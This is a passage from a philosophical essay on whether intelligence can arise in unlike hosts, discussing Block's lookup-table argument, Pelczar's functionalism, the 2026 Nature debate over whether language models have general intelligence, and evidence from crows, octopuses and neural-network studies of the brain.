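California ground squirrels look clever when they chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on their bodies to disguise their scent, but stupid when they freeze in front of cars. Desmond and Haslam regard both as inflexible responses that usually keep a squirrel alive, and they think the apparent difference in intelligence comes from the observer. They also argue that people stop calling a machine's achievement intelligent once they can predict it, because it no longer surprises them. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the same habit in its title.

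Their account also explains why the heuristic misleads people about nonhumans. A person who speaks fluently can almost certainly plan dinner too, because the two abilities develop together in humans, but a sea otter that uses tools can't necessarily count. This difference supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning about IQ tests, and would support it even if intelligence didn't depend on the observer's judgment.

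The story about leopards doesn't show that intelligence is in the eye of the beholder. Disgust probably evolved to keep people away from spoiled meat, but whether meat contains dangerous bacteria doesn't depend on anybody's disgust. Desmond and Haslam mention a jumping spider, *Portia*, that plans a roundabout route to its prey and follows it even when the prey is out of sight. As they say, this discovery surprised people but didn't change what the spiders had been doing, which is what interests a functionalist. Desmond and Haslam also say that people are prone to "false positives" when they see intelligence in animals, but people can be wrong about this only if there is a fact about whether an animal is intelligent.

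People can also change their minds about machines because of new evidence, rather than because their surprise has faded. Chollet discounts a chess program's skill because its developers can give it that skill without giving it any wider ability. People once reasonably took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, and chess programs showed that they were wrong.

### Generality without intelligence

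Researchers could respond to these problems by no longer using the word "intelligence". In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that researchers assess AI systems for generality alone. They find three assumptions behind current tests and keep only the first: that a system should do well at many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence (stability), and that intelligence is a real property that explains success (realism). Part of their evidence is that language models' scores on ARC, Chollet's set of abstract puzzles, poorly predict which models people prefer and which do well at practical tasks.

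Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains her robot across all three games, and it learns skills that transfer between them. The second decides that only handball and badminton matter, so his robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds nothing that meets the conflicting demands of all three games. The story illustrates the proposal but isn't evidence for it, because Dhar and colleagues decide how each robot turns out.

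They have a better argument against realism. People who are good at one task are often good at others, but this may be because the tasks overlap, as badminton and handball both need quick feet. In that case a single hidden cause adds nothing. (Whether the statistics support a general factor in humans or machines is a separate dispute.)

Dropping the word "intelligence" doesn't settle how much weight each task should get. Dhar and colleagues define generality as expected performance over some mix of tasks, and somebody has to choose that mix. A robot that excels at badminton but rides horses badly is a good buy only for some owners. They also classify Legg and Hutter's definition as a version of the generality view, so a functionalist could adopt Dhar and colleagues' proposal and keep using the word "intelligence".

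Proponents of this view give up an explanation of why a system's success should continue. They show that testing a system on more tasks gives a better estimate of how it will do on others, provided the others come from the same mix. But people wanted the concept of general intelligence largely to judge how a system will do on new kinds of tasks, and its average score on the old tasks does not guarantee success on those.

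### The comparison with health

A defender of general intelligence can point out that health is also vague and has many parts, such as the state of the heart, the joints and the eyes. No single number captures it, yet a marathon runner with a cold is plainly healthier than a patient in intensive care.

This reply works when every reasonable way of weighing the parts gives the same order. Nobody can rank the two earlier hosts, one scoring 9 and 2 and the other 2 and 9, without choosing weights, but a third host that scored 1 on both tests would come last on any weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept such judgements, since they say chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric". The reply also works when a purpose supplies the weights. An airline can decide whether a pilot is healthy enough to fly, and a firm can decide which of two agents is better at its bookkeeping.

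Health is much harder to compare between kinds of organism than within one. A vet can tell that a dog is healthy and a forester can tell that an oak is, but nobody would say that the two have the same amount of health, because each is judged by what is normal for its kind. If intelligence is similar, a crow can be bright for a crow without having any place on a human scale. A language-model agent is harder still to judge, because it has no species or natural way of life to set a standard. We might judge it by its makers' purposes instead, but we would learn only whether it was a good product.

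Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a "thick" concept, like health, because the word both describes and evaluates. They think people disagree about the definition because their values conflict. Most people want to avoid pain and an early death, which makes many comparisons of health easy. They agree much less about whether tact, arithmetic or skill with one's hands should count for most in intelligence. The comparison with health therefore supports a shared definition and many rankings, but not a single scale for humans, animals and machines.

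### The four hosts

An adult human has a wide range of abilities and, unsurprisingly, does well on tests that other humans wrote. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call her intelligence fairly general, while LeCun would call it specialized but adaptable.

The crow is good at the tasks its life requires, and it may well have some general intelligence in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense. But on this view, there is no answer to whether it is more intelligent than the language-model agent. The crow can feed itself in a forest, which the agent can't do, but it can't edit code as the agent can.

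The agent is a strange intelligence, so one brilliant result or one foolish mistake is weak evidence of its other abilities. A useful description would list the kinds of task it can do and under what conditions. Barack and Jaegle would insist on including its tools, because an agent can do different things with a browser than without one.

The lookup table is awkward for this view. Its conversational abilities match a person's exactly, and Barack and Jaegle refuse to identify intelligence with any particular mechanism, so they have little reason to exclude it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could call it familiar on the outside and very strange on the inside, if looking up an entry counts as using information. Desmond and Haslam would expect people to be impressed until they learned how it worked. Anyone who thinks intelligence isn't one thing can't object that the table lacks it, and can only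 name particular things the table can't do, such as getting a grub out of a hole.

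## Does it matter how a result is produced?

A person who finds nothing wrong with a language-model agent's answers may still object to how it produces them. They may think that the right process is part of what intelligence is, or only that a suspicious process is evidence against it. On the first view, intelligence is like a banknote. A perfect copy is a forgery because a genuine note has to come from the central bank. On the second view, intelligence is like a diamond, which is still a diamond if it was grown in a laboratory. A jeweller who learns that a stone came from a costume shop has good reason to doubt that it is a diamond, but the shop no longer matters if tests show that it is.

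### Aunt Bertha's replies

The lookup table is the best-known argument for the banknote view. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* uses it against a definition of intelligence that Block had first made as strong as he could. He started from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by picking out key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

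Block therefore removed the judge, and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks whatever. A paralysed person has this capacity even if she can't use it, and so does a clever person who pretends to be stupid. Then he described a machine that has it too:

1. The programmers consider every conversation that people could type in an hour. There are enormously many, but not infinitely many, because people can type only so much in that time.
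2. They keep the conversations in which the second speaker always makes sense. To make the replies convincing, they might choose the ones that a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would give.
3. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
4. When she answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on for an hour.

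Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it with a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, taking white against one and black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are playing each other. Nobody who knew this would admire his chess. Block argues that people already accept, as part of the ordinary concept of intelligence, that a good performance can mislead when it echoes somebody else's intelligence.

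Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism. His argument rules out at least one process but doesn't make any particular process necessary. He imagines that we meet Martians who talk, trade and make films as well as we do, and then discover that they think by different methods. Perhaps we reason directly in English, while they first translate every sentence into a logical code. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. Nor does his argument favour organisms. He says that if people ever build a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence will belong to the machine itself.

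He is less sure what to say if humans also turned out to work by lookup. He considers the option that "intelligence" refers to whatever humans do when they think, in which case the machine would be intelligent. He thinks this possibility doesn't harm his argument, because common sense and psychology both indicate that human brains don't work this way. But if he took that option, his verdict on the machine would depend partly on facts about how human brains work.

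### The size of the table

The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The programmers could save space by storing shared beginnings only once and writing a single reply to each remark. The visitor would still make fifty of the hundred remarks, so the table would have 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, and one more remark from her would multiply that by 10¹⁵.

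Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. The definition he attacks is a claim about the concept of intelligence, and one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. For example, a definition of "bachelor" that included married men would be wrong even if every man were single.

Coelho Mollo grants that such machines are conceivable, but he says that the laws of nature rule them out, and he doubts that our intuitions about them deserve much weight. He also offers his four marks because they are useful to scientists, not as a definition. Block had partly anticipated this move when he accepted that somebody might defend a behavioural conception of intelligence as fruitful for science, though he complained that nobody had given the slightest reason to think it would be. Coelho Mollo's five requirements are an attempt to give such a reason, so the two philosophers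 disagree less than they seem to. Block is right about the concept if we trust his intuition about the table, and Coelho Mollo can still be right about what researchers should look for.

The size of the table matters more to the jeweller's question. No table that large can exist, so a real machine that could talk sensibly about anything for an hour would have to do something other than look up complete conversations. We could therefore infer something about its insides from its behaviour, and how much we could infer would depend on how difficult the conversation was. Block points out that real people misread sentences, get bored and ramble, and that a modest table combined with some of Weizenbaum's tricks might do as well as most people.

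Some researchers would add to the definition that a system has to produce its sensible replies without an explosive search. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, said that preventing such explosions is the task of intelligence. Block answers that adding this condition concedes his point, because the condition concerns how the replies are produced.

His verdicts are less convincing when the machine does more of the computing itself. He imagines a computer that predicts what a philosopher would type by calculating the movement of every particle in her body, and he believes it isn't intelligent because it is computing trajectories, not doing philosophy. But nobody thought of this computer's replies in advance, so if it produces an argument that the philosopher herself never got round to making, it is hard to say whose intelligence it echoes.

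### Pelczar's two arguments

As an input-output functionalist, Pelczar rejects Block's verdict on the table. His first argument is about causes:

1. Our cognitive features are the ones primarily responsible for the behaviour, and the dispositions to behave, that people normally take as evidence of a mind.
2. The features primarily responsible for these are the input-output features of our brains.
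3. So our cognitive features are input-output features of our brains.

Pelczar uses "primarily responsible" to mean that these features are typically the direct causes of the behaviour. The first premise is supposed to be a platitude. We ordinarily think, for example, that a woman's belief that a tiger is nearby makes her run. The second premise relies on the fact that events deep inside a brain can move the body only by affecting the brain's output.

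A mainstream functionalist might reply with the example of a vending machine. The machine drops a bag of crisps when somebody inserts a coin and presses a button, which is a fact about its inputs and outputs. But the coin sensor and the motor seem to explain why the crisps fell better than the machine's tendency to respond to coins does. Similarly, a belief might be part of the machinery that makes a brain respond as it does, and not the pattern of its responses. Pelczar foresees this reply and asks why belief should require one kind of machinery if another kind would produce all the same responses.

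His second argument starts from the claim that brains evolved to think, as lungs evolved to breathe. The genes that build a brain spread mainly because the brain makes the body behave in advantageous ways, and only the brain's input-output properties determine how the body behaves. The wiring in between affects selection only through its contribution to those properties and through secondary matters such as saving energy. So if brains were selected mainly for cognition, he concludes, cognition consists in input-output properties.

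This argument may prove less than Pelczar wants. A brain's input-output properties include how it would respond in every possible situation, but selection can act only on responses to situations that actually arose. Early humans, for example, did not survive because of how they would have played chess. People can play chess because the wiring that helped their ancestors hunt and gossip also works for chess, so the wiring explains why ancient successes led to modern ones. A mainstream functionalist could say that this ability to handle new cases is the best candidate for intelligence, and that it is a property of the wiring.

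Pelczar's main defence is that his opponents have no good reason to require a particular kind of wiring. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson say that the lookup table lacks a mind because it is static, with everything written down in advance and only the current page changing. Pelczar replies that the current page depends on what happened earlier, which is a kind of adaptation. He then imagines a demon who, before Pelczar's birth, wrote down every state that his brain could ever be in. The notebook wouldn't deprive him of a mind. He thinks it still wouldn't if his brain could not change by itself and the demon moved it from one state to the next by following the notebook.

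Pelczar gives a similar answer to people who object that the table is wasteful. A computer that takes a trillion steps a second needs about 40 billion years for a procedure of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but only ten billionths of a second for one of 100² steps. That's an excellent reason to prefer the second procedure, but Pelczar sees no reason to think that only the second could belong to a mind. He points out that warm-blooded animals spend far more energy than lizards on controlling their temperature, and they still control it. Here Pelczar sides with Legg and Hutter in their disagreement with Wang.

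The philosopher Jens Kipper has proposed that a system is intelligent to the extent that it relies on compressing data, which the table doesn't do at all. Pelczar treats compression as one more way to save resources, but it also helps anything with limited experience to deal with new cases. A table of the products of all pairs of numbers below a million has about a trillion entries, while the rule for long multiplication fits on a page and also gives the right answer for numbers that aren't in the table. Compression would merely save resources for a table that already covered every possible case, but every real host meets new cases, and what it does with them depends on whether it has found something like the rule.

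A follower of Pelczar could agree with all this and still hold that process is never *part* of intelligence. Process would matter for the jeweller's reason, because it tells us how a host is likely to behave in situations where nobody has seen it.

### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that people judging whether another person is intelligent "do not attempt to peer inside their heads", but rely on what she says and does and on the problems she solves. They think that machines should, in fairness, be judged by the same standard. In their view, no single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates.

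Chen and colleagues arrange this evidence in three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university. The lowest tier, the level of the Turing test, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues say that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to require the third of machines when we don't require it of people.

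The evidence for the lowest tier includes an experiment from March 2025, also at the University of California San Diego, in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. Because the model scored higher than real people, the result suggests that the judges were looking for the wrong signs. The case of Weizenbaum's secretary also shows how little it can take to impress somebody. The expert tier is much better evidence, since solving a mathematics problem doesn't depend on impressing anyone.

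In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that very different processes can produce similar outputs. They mention pigeons that learned to tell whether a photograph had people in it, even in pictures they had never seen. Nobody infers from this that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

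Their more recent example compares how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same final classifications as the people. But when the evidence about a controversial source was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm judgement, and mentioned the missing corroboration or the consequences of a mistake. The models tended to classify the same sources confidently, even when the material they were given explicitly described the evidence as uncertain. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on what sounds plausible instead of weighing the evidence.

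If that is right, it is a serious weakness. But the researchers discovered it by observing behaviour, so it doesn't show that behaviour is a poor guide to intelligence. A person who says "I can't tell" and a model that says "reliable" have given different answers. The people and the models agreed only in their final labels, which left out much of what they had done. Similarly, an experimenter can test whether the pigeons understand anything about people by setting them a different task. The example is therefore a strong reason not to judge a system by its score on one test, but it barely weakens Chen and colleagues' claim that enough varied behaviour is good evidence of intelligence.

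Chen and colleagues rely on outputs in some places where examining a system's internal workings might help. Critics say that language models have no model of the world, and Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. An input-output functionalist would accept this answer, but a mainstream functionalist would also want to know what produces the predictions. Chen and colleagues also dismiss the complaint that models need vastly more examples than children do, on the grounds that a chess master who took ten years to reach her level is as good a player as one who took a single year. The two players are equally good, but Chollet would say that the example concerns skill at chess, and that the faster learner has shown more intelligence.

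### Origin as evidence

Two other replies argue that it isn't a bias to treat people and machines differently. In *AI and the human mind*, a further letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues treat human minds and language models as black boxes, when only human minds are. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, so we have no rival to the explanation that people are intelligent. Engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. In Vannacci's view, that mechanism already explains the models' behaviour, and showing that a machine was intelligent would require behaviour that its known mechanism couldn't explain.

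This sets a standard that no machine could meet once people understood how the machine worked. If neuroscientists could explain every human sentence by the firing of neurons, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. A complete explanation of a mechanism can leave descriptions at another level true, just as a clock still keeps time after someone has explained its springs and gears.

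It is also doubtful that anyone has such an account of language models. Vannacci admits that their complexity makes it hard to retrace the steps behind an output. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring, from the fact that models learned by predicting text, that predicting text is all they do. After this first stage, developers train most models further for other purposes. The goal of someone's training also doesn't fully describe what she learned, since a student may read chemistry only to pass an exam and still learn some chemistry.

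The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a stronger case in the comments on Daily Nous. He argues that when we infer from what a person says that she is intelligent, we look for the best explanation of all the evidence, including the fact that she is a human being with a normal brain who isn't secretly using a phone. In a grocery shop, he can tell at a glance whether something was grown. If he knew that many people had spent years making objects that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough, and he doesn't think it would be biased to want more evidence.

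An invented example shows how good this argument is. In a class of 200 students, 100 understand a topic and 100 don't. Of those who understand it, 90 write a good essay, and of the others, only 5 do. A teacher who reads a good essay can therefore be about 95% sure that its writer understands the topic (90 of 95). If everyone can use a phone, and 80 of the students who don't understand the topic now write good essays, the same essay makes it only about 53% likely that its writer understands (90 of 170). The probability falls even though the essay and the meaning of "understand" stay the same.

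Maudlin is right that origin is evidence. But a teacher who suspects students of looking up answers on their phones can test her suspicion by collecting the phones and asking a question she has just made up. Maudlin doesn't seem to allow a similar test for machines. When another commenter asked whether performance alone could ever persuade him that a system was intelligent, he said no, because of the lookup table. He added that language models show that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

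Maudlin also claims more than he needs to in his comparison with fruit. Whether something was grown depends on its history, so even a perfect copy of an apple would not count as grown, but whether it is nourishing depends on what it can do now. Maudlin has given good reasons to be more careful about machines, but he has not shown that being intelligent is more like being grown than like being nourishing.

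Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that engineers built language models to produce the signs that functionalists look for, so using those signs to evaluate the models is circular. This is a fair warning about any test that developers have trained for. But a driving school also prepares its pupils for a test, and that test is worthless only if they then can't drive on other roads. Salvaggio accepts that in programming, where code either runs or doesn't, a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He thinks consoling a lonely person is different, because consolation has to come from someone.

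### Two ways to misjudge a machine

Millière and the philosopher Charles Rathkopf warn against two anthropocentric errors in judging language models. One is to assume that whenever a model fails a task, it lacks the ability the task is meant to test. The other is to dismiss a model's success because the model uses a method unlike ours.

Research on grammar illustrates the first error. A model that gives the wrong answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical might only be bad at talking about grammar. As Millière and Buckner explain, researchers therefore give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". This tests whether the model follows the rule for subject-verb agreement without asking it to discuss the rule. People likewise accept that native speakers know the rule, though few could explain why "is" is wrong here.

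The second error is to count a method against a machine merely because it is strange, which Block wanted to avoid when he brought in the Martians. A method should count against a machine only if it lacks something that intelligence needs or is likely to fail where a better method would not. Block thought that his table lacked a kind of "richness" in its processing, but he admitted that he couldn't say much about what this richness was. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a better criticism, that the models fail to respond to uncertainty, because this would be a fault in any judge of news sources, human or not. Calling the models' judgement "statistical" adds nothing to that criticism.

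### Computing or recalling

Whether a model works out its answers or recalls them is partly an empirical question. Millière and Buckner review the evidence and conclude that language models are not literally Blockheads. Models memorize some passages word for word, but they can memorize only so much, and they produce text that is not in their training data.

A more careful sceptic says that models only fill in gaps between examples they have seen, and fail when a problem is too different from all of them. The sceptic can point to cases where a small change in wording makes a model's performance collapse. Test questions may also have leaked into the training data. And it is not very surprising if a model that has read thousands of chess games can suggest a plausible move.

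The cleanest way to test this is to control the text a model is trained on. In a 2025 experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers trained models only on text in which every verb stood right next to its subject. The models still chose the right form of the verb in new sentences where many words separated the two. They couldn't have memorized examples of this, because the training text contained none. A rule such as "agree with the nearest noun" would also have produced the wrong form in a sentence like the one about the keys and the cabinet.

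Researchers can also intervene inside the network. A pattern of activity might match whether the subject is singular or plural without the model using it. To test this, researchers have erased the information, and the models became worse at matching verbs to subjects. More recent work has traced "circuits", small parts of a network that carry out a particular grammatical computation. This is good evidence that the models compute their answers about grammar, but a model that has learned a rule for verbs may still rely on shortcuts when it answers medical questions.

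Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical research from 2025 in which models stayed accurate when the researchers removed key parts of the input, but became unstable after minor changes to the questions. This suggests that a model can give correct answers without using the information it is supposed to interpret. Similarly, a doctor who gives the right diagnosis without seeing the X-ray hasn't read it, however good her record is. Findings like these also show why there is unlikely to be a single answer to whether language models rely on memory or computation. People use both in arithmetic, since they recall that seven eights are fifty-six but calculate 47 times 83.

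### Unsolved problems

Unsolved problems are a natural test because there is no known answer to recall. By early 2026, models had produced correct proofs for some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept the proofs but deny that they are evidence of general intelligence. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they say that the results mainly reflect an ability to search, recombine and repeat existing techniques quickly, and that some Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had tried them.

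That may be a fair description of those proofs, but if so, the models were doing more than recalling answers. Searching through techniques and combining them is a form of computation, and human mathematicians do much of their work this way. The remaining claim is about how original the proofs were. It covers only what models had proved by the beginning of 2026, so extending it to later models would require examining their proofs.

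Mathematicians can tell from a proof itself whether it introduces a new idea or applies a familiar method to a neglected problem, without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it. A sufficiently original proof would therefore refute the claim that models only recombine what others have done, and it would also bear on Chen and colleagues' superhuman tier. No proof could settle the dispute between Block and Pelczar, since a lookup table could in principle contain the same proof. But a mathematician deciding whether to trust the same system with her next problem would have good reason to ask how it found the last one.

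## Has the same intelligence arisen in different hosts?

A crow and a child can both use a stick to get food out of a box. This doesn't show that they have the same ability, and even if they do, their brains may produce it in the same way. Multiple realizability requires the same ability to be produced in different ways. People who think that intelligence has arisen in unlike hosts therefore need evidence about what each host can do and how it does it.

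### Putnam's bet

Putnam (1975, first published 1967) argued in *The nature of mental states* against the theory that each kind of mental state is a physical-chemical state of the brain. For pain, the theory requires one such state that occurs in any mammal, reptile, octopus or extraterrestrial that is in pain, and that could not occur in a creature incapable of pain. The same must hold for every other kind of mental state, so a single failure would refute the theory. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that there is one, perhaps hunger, which could involve different physical-chemical states in mammals and octopuses.

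Putnam admitted that he could be wrong. The eyes of octopuses and mammals have virtually identical structures, even though they evolved from different kinds of cells. Evolution might likewise arrive at the same physical basis for pain everywhere, though he considered this an ambitious hypothesis.

Putnam also had a positive argument for functionalism. We recognize hunger and thirst by behaviour, and similar behaviour is better evidence of similar functional organization than of similar physical details. But some of the similarity between species follows simply from how we use the words, as he partly acknowledged. We wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless it tried to drink and stopped when it had drunk enough, so all thirsty animals must share a rough pattern. Likewise, if "intelligent" means only "gets the food out of the box", the crow and the child must share that ability if we call them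 both intelligent.

### Two corkscrews

The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro think that Putnam and his followers counted differences too generously. No two brains are exactly alike, so if any physical difference were enough, every mental state would be multiply realized. Levin, in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, their book of 2016, quotes the stricter test that they propose. It amounts to four questions, which they try out on a waiter's corkscrew, with its single hinged lever, and a corkscrew with two levers:

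1. Are they the same kind of thing in one classification? Yes. Both remove corks by twisting in a screw and pulling the cork and the bottle apart.
2. Are they different kinds of thing in another? Yes, if we sort them by mechanism.
3. Do the features that separate them help to make them corkscrews? Yes, because the levers supply the pull.
4. Is the difference more than the ordinary variation within each kind? Yes. One waiter's corkscrew may be stiffer than another, but none has two levers.

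So these two types are different ways of being a corkscrew. A difference in metal alone doesn't count as a different way, because either type can be made of steel or aluminium.

Even this example depends on how closely we look. Someone could say that both corkscrews use the same mechanism, a screw and a lever, and that the second lever is a detail. *Functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020) quotes a dilemma from Shapiro that seems to threaten every such case. If two corkscrews work by different causal powers, they are different kinds of thing, so no single kind has been realized twice. But a thing can belong to more than one kind. The two corkscrews are different kinds of lever and the same kind of tool, which is why the test uses two classifications.

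In another review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, Godman reports that Polger and Shapiro accept one clear case of multiple realization from nature. An insect's compound eye and a mammal's camera-like eye both count as eyes, but they form images in different ways. The octopus's eye and the mammal's would presumably not be such a case if the two are as similar as Putnam said.

Their verdict on the rewired ferrets is more debatable. Levin reports that the ferrets saw better the more their auditory cortex had come to resemble visual cortex, which is a good reason to doubt that the realizer was different. But Godman thinks that treating their poorer sight as a different capacity sets too strict a standard. Psychologists study working memory as a single capacity even though people differ in it.

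Polger and Shapiro treat memory in a similar way. Sea slugs, mice and people all have memory despite their very different nervous systems, but Polger and Shapiro argue that "memory" covers several related capacities, and that the physical differences come with psychological ones. Splitting a capacity like this is sometimes good science, but it can go too far. Baysan, in *Review of Polger & Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book*, uses the example of swimming. If swimming is exactly what humans do in water, then fish don't swim, and a person determined to avoid multiple realization could always do so by inventing a separate capacity called "fish-swimming".

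If a pair of hosts fails the test because their capacities differ, functionalists have lost an example. If it fails because the hosts produce the same capacity in the same way, but in different material, they are like the steel and aluminium corkscrews. Polger and Shapiro wouldn't call that multiple realization, but it would give functionalists the result they wanted, that the material made no difference.

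### Crows

In 2018, Auguste von Bayern and colleagues gave eight New Caledonian crows a box with food inside, behind a door with a narrow gap at the bottom. All eight quickly learned to push a long stick through the gap and slide the food to an opening at the side. The experimenters then replaced the long sticks with pieces too short to reach the food, some of them hollow so that others could fit inside. Without being shown how, four of the crows joined two pieces and used the longer tool to get the food, and one crow later made tools from three and four pieces.

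This is impressive flexibility, since the crows had to make something that would be useful only once finished. But four of the eight failed, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the successful birds imagined the longer tool beforehand or played with the pieces and noticed what they had made.

Recordings from inside the brain can help answer that sort of question. In 2013, Lena Veit and Andreas Nieder trained crows to look at a picture, remember it, and then choose either the same picture or a different one. On each trial, a sight or a sound signalled which rule applied. Using both kinds of signal let the experimenters distinguish brain cells that responded to the rule from cells that responded only to a colour or a noise. They found cells whose activity depended on the rule. Researchers had earlier found cells like this in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, but the crows' cells were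 in a part of the forebrain that lacks the six-layered structure of mammalian cortex.

Crows can follow an abstract rule without a layered cortex. Whether this passes Polger and Shapiro's test depends on how the circuits work, not just on what they look like. Two studies published in February 2025 offer evidence about how such circuits evolved. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared sensory circuits in the forebrains of chicks, geckos and mice. The circuits have similar functions, but their neurons form at different times and in different regions of the embryo, and the patterns of gene activity in the developing neurons diverge early. They concluded that birds and mammals probably evolved their more advanced sensory processing separately.

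Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues compared the types of cell in the forebrains of chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other cells, with mice and reptiles, but many of their excitatory neurons, which activate other cells, have become quite different. They also found that excitatory neurons in two separate regions of the bird forebrain grow more alike late in development, so cells can reach similar patterns of gene activity from different starting points.

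If bird and mammal circuits began differently but ended up working alike, they fail the third question of the test, just as two identical corkscrews from different factories are not two ways of removing a cork. They would resemble Putnam's eyes and support Polger and Shapiro's suspicion that there are few ways to do a demanding job. Neither study involved crows or tested what any animal could do. The evidence from birds is enough to refute the view that intelligence needs a layered cortex, but it can't settle whether intelligence needs neurons, because crows have them too.

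### Octopuses

The octopus should be a better test, since its last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. A common octopus has about half a billion neurons, most of them outside the central brain, and its arms can do much of their own sensing and moving.

This raises doubt about whether an octopus can combine what it sees with what its arm does. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues tested this in 2011 with a transparent maze that an octopus had to solve with one arm. The octopus could see which of three compartments held the reward, but the arm had to leave the water on the way, so the arm couldn't find the food by taste. The animals took a long time to learn the task, but most succeeded, so the central brain can guide an arm to a place that only the eyes have located.

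People easily steer an arm by sight, with the help of an orderly map of the body in the brain. Experimenters who stimulated the higher motor centres of octopuses found no such map. Perhaps octopuses solve the same problem by a different method, which would be a good candidate for multiple realization. But Polger and Shapiro could reply that an animal that needs long training to steer one arm by sight doesn't have the human ability. They say more generally that the physical differences between humans and octopuses come with functional differences.

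The data on octopuses are too limited to settle the question. Experiments typically involve a handful of animals and a single task. In one of the best-known, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported in 1992 that octopuses learn which ball to attack by watching another octopus, but the report soon met with criticism. A few clever escapes from tanks can't show that an animal is competent at many kinds of task. Octopuses learn and solve some problems with an unusual nervous system, but we can't say that they have the *general* intelligence that crows or humans have.

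Very different animals may also have more in common than their anatomy suggests. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, describes an experiment in which fruit flies saw a large object and a small one, flickering at different rates. Flies usually prefer the large object, and their brain activity reflects the rate of its flicker. When the experimenters used a reward circuit in the flies' brains to make the small object attractive, the flies attended to it more often, and a faster rhythm in their brains synchronized with its flicker. Brain rhythms also seem to play a role in human attention. Flies have no cortex, so an anatomist would see two very different realizers of attention. Godfrey-Smith sees many possible layouts, all dependent on general features of nervous systems that a present-day computer would lack.

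### Brains and artificial networks

Artificial neural networks are an obvious candidate for a host without that biology. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) call them the most plausible man-made realizations of sophisticated cognitive functions so far. Their evidence includes studies in which researchers predicted brain activity from the networks' internal states.

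In a typical study, researchers give the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or a monkey. They fit a formula that predicts the brain's activity from the network's, then test it on pictures or sentences they held back. Because brain recordings are noisy, they usually report how much of the explainable variation the network predicts, leaving out the part that no model could predict.

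Artificial neural networks can predict much of the variation in brain responses. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that a network built to recognize objects predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation in the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening to language. The best models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation in responses to sentences.

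That second result is less impressive than it sounds. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the same kind of data in 2024 and 2025. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. If researchers shuffle the sentences before dividing them into a fitting set and a test set, many test sentences will have been read within seconds of a sentence in the fitting set. With the data split this way, a simple measure based only on closeness in time predicted the brain scans better than the language models did. They also found that features such as sentence length and word position could account for the surprisingly good scores of untrained networks.

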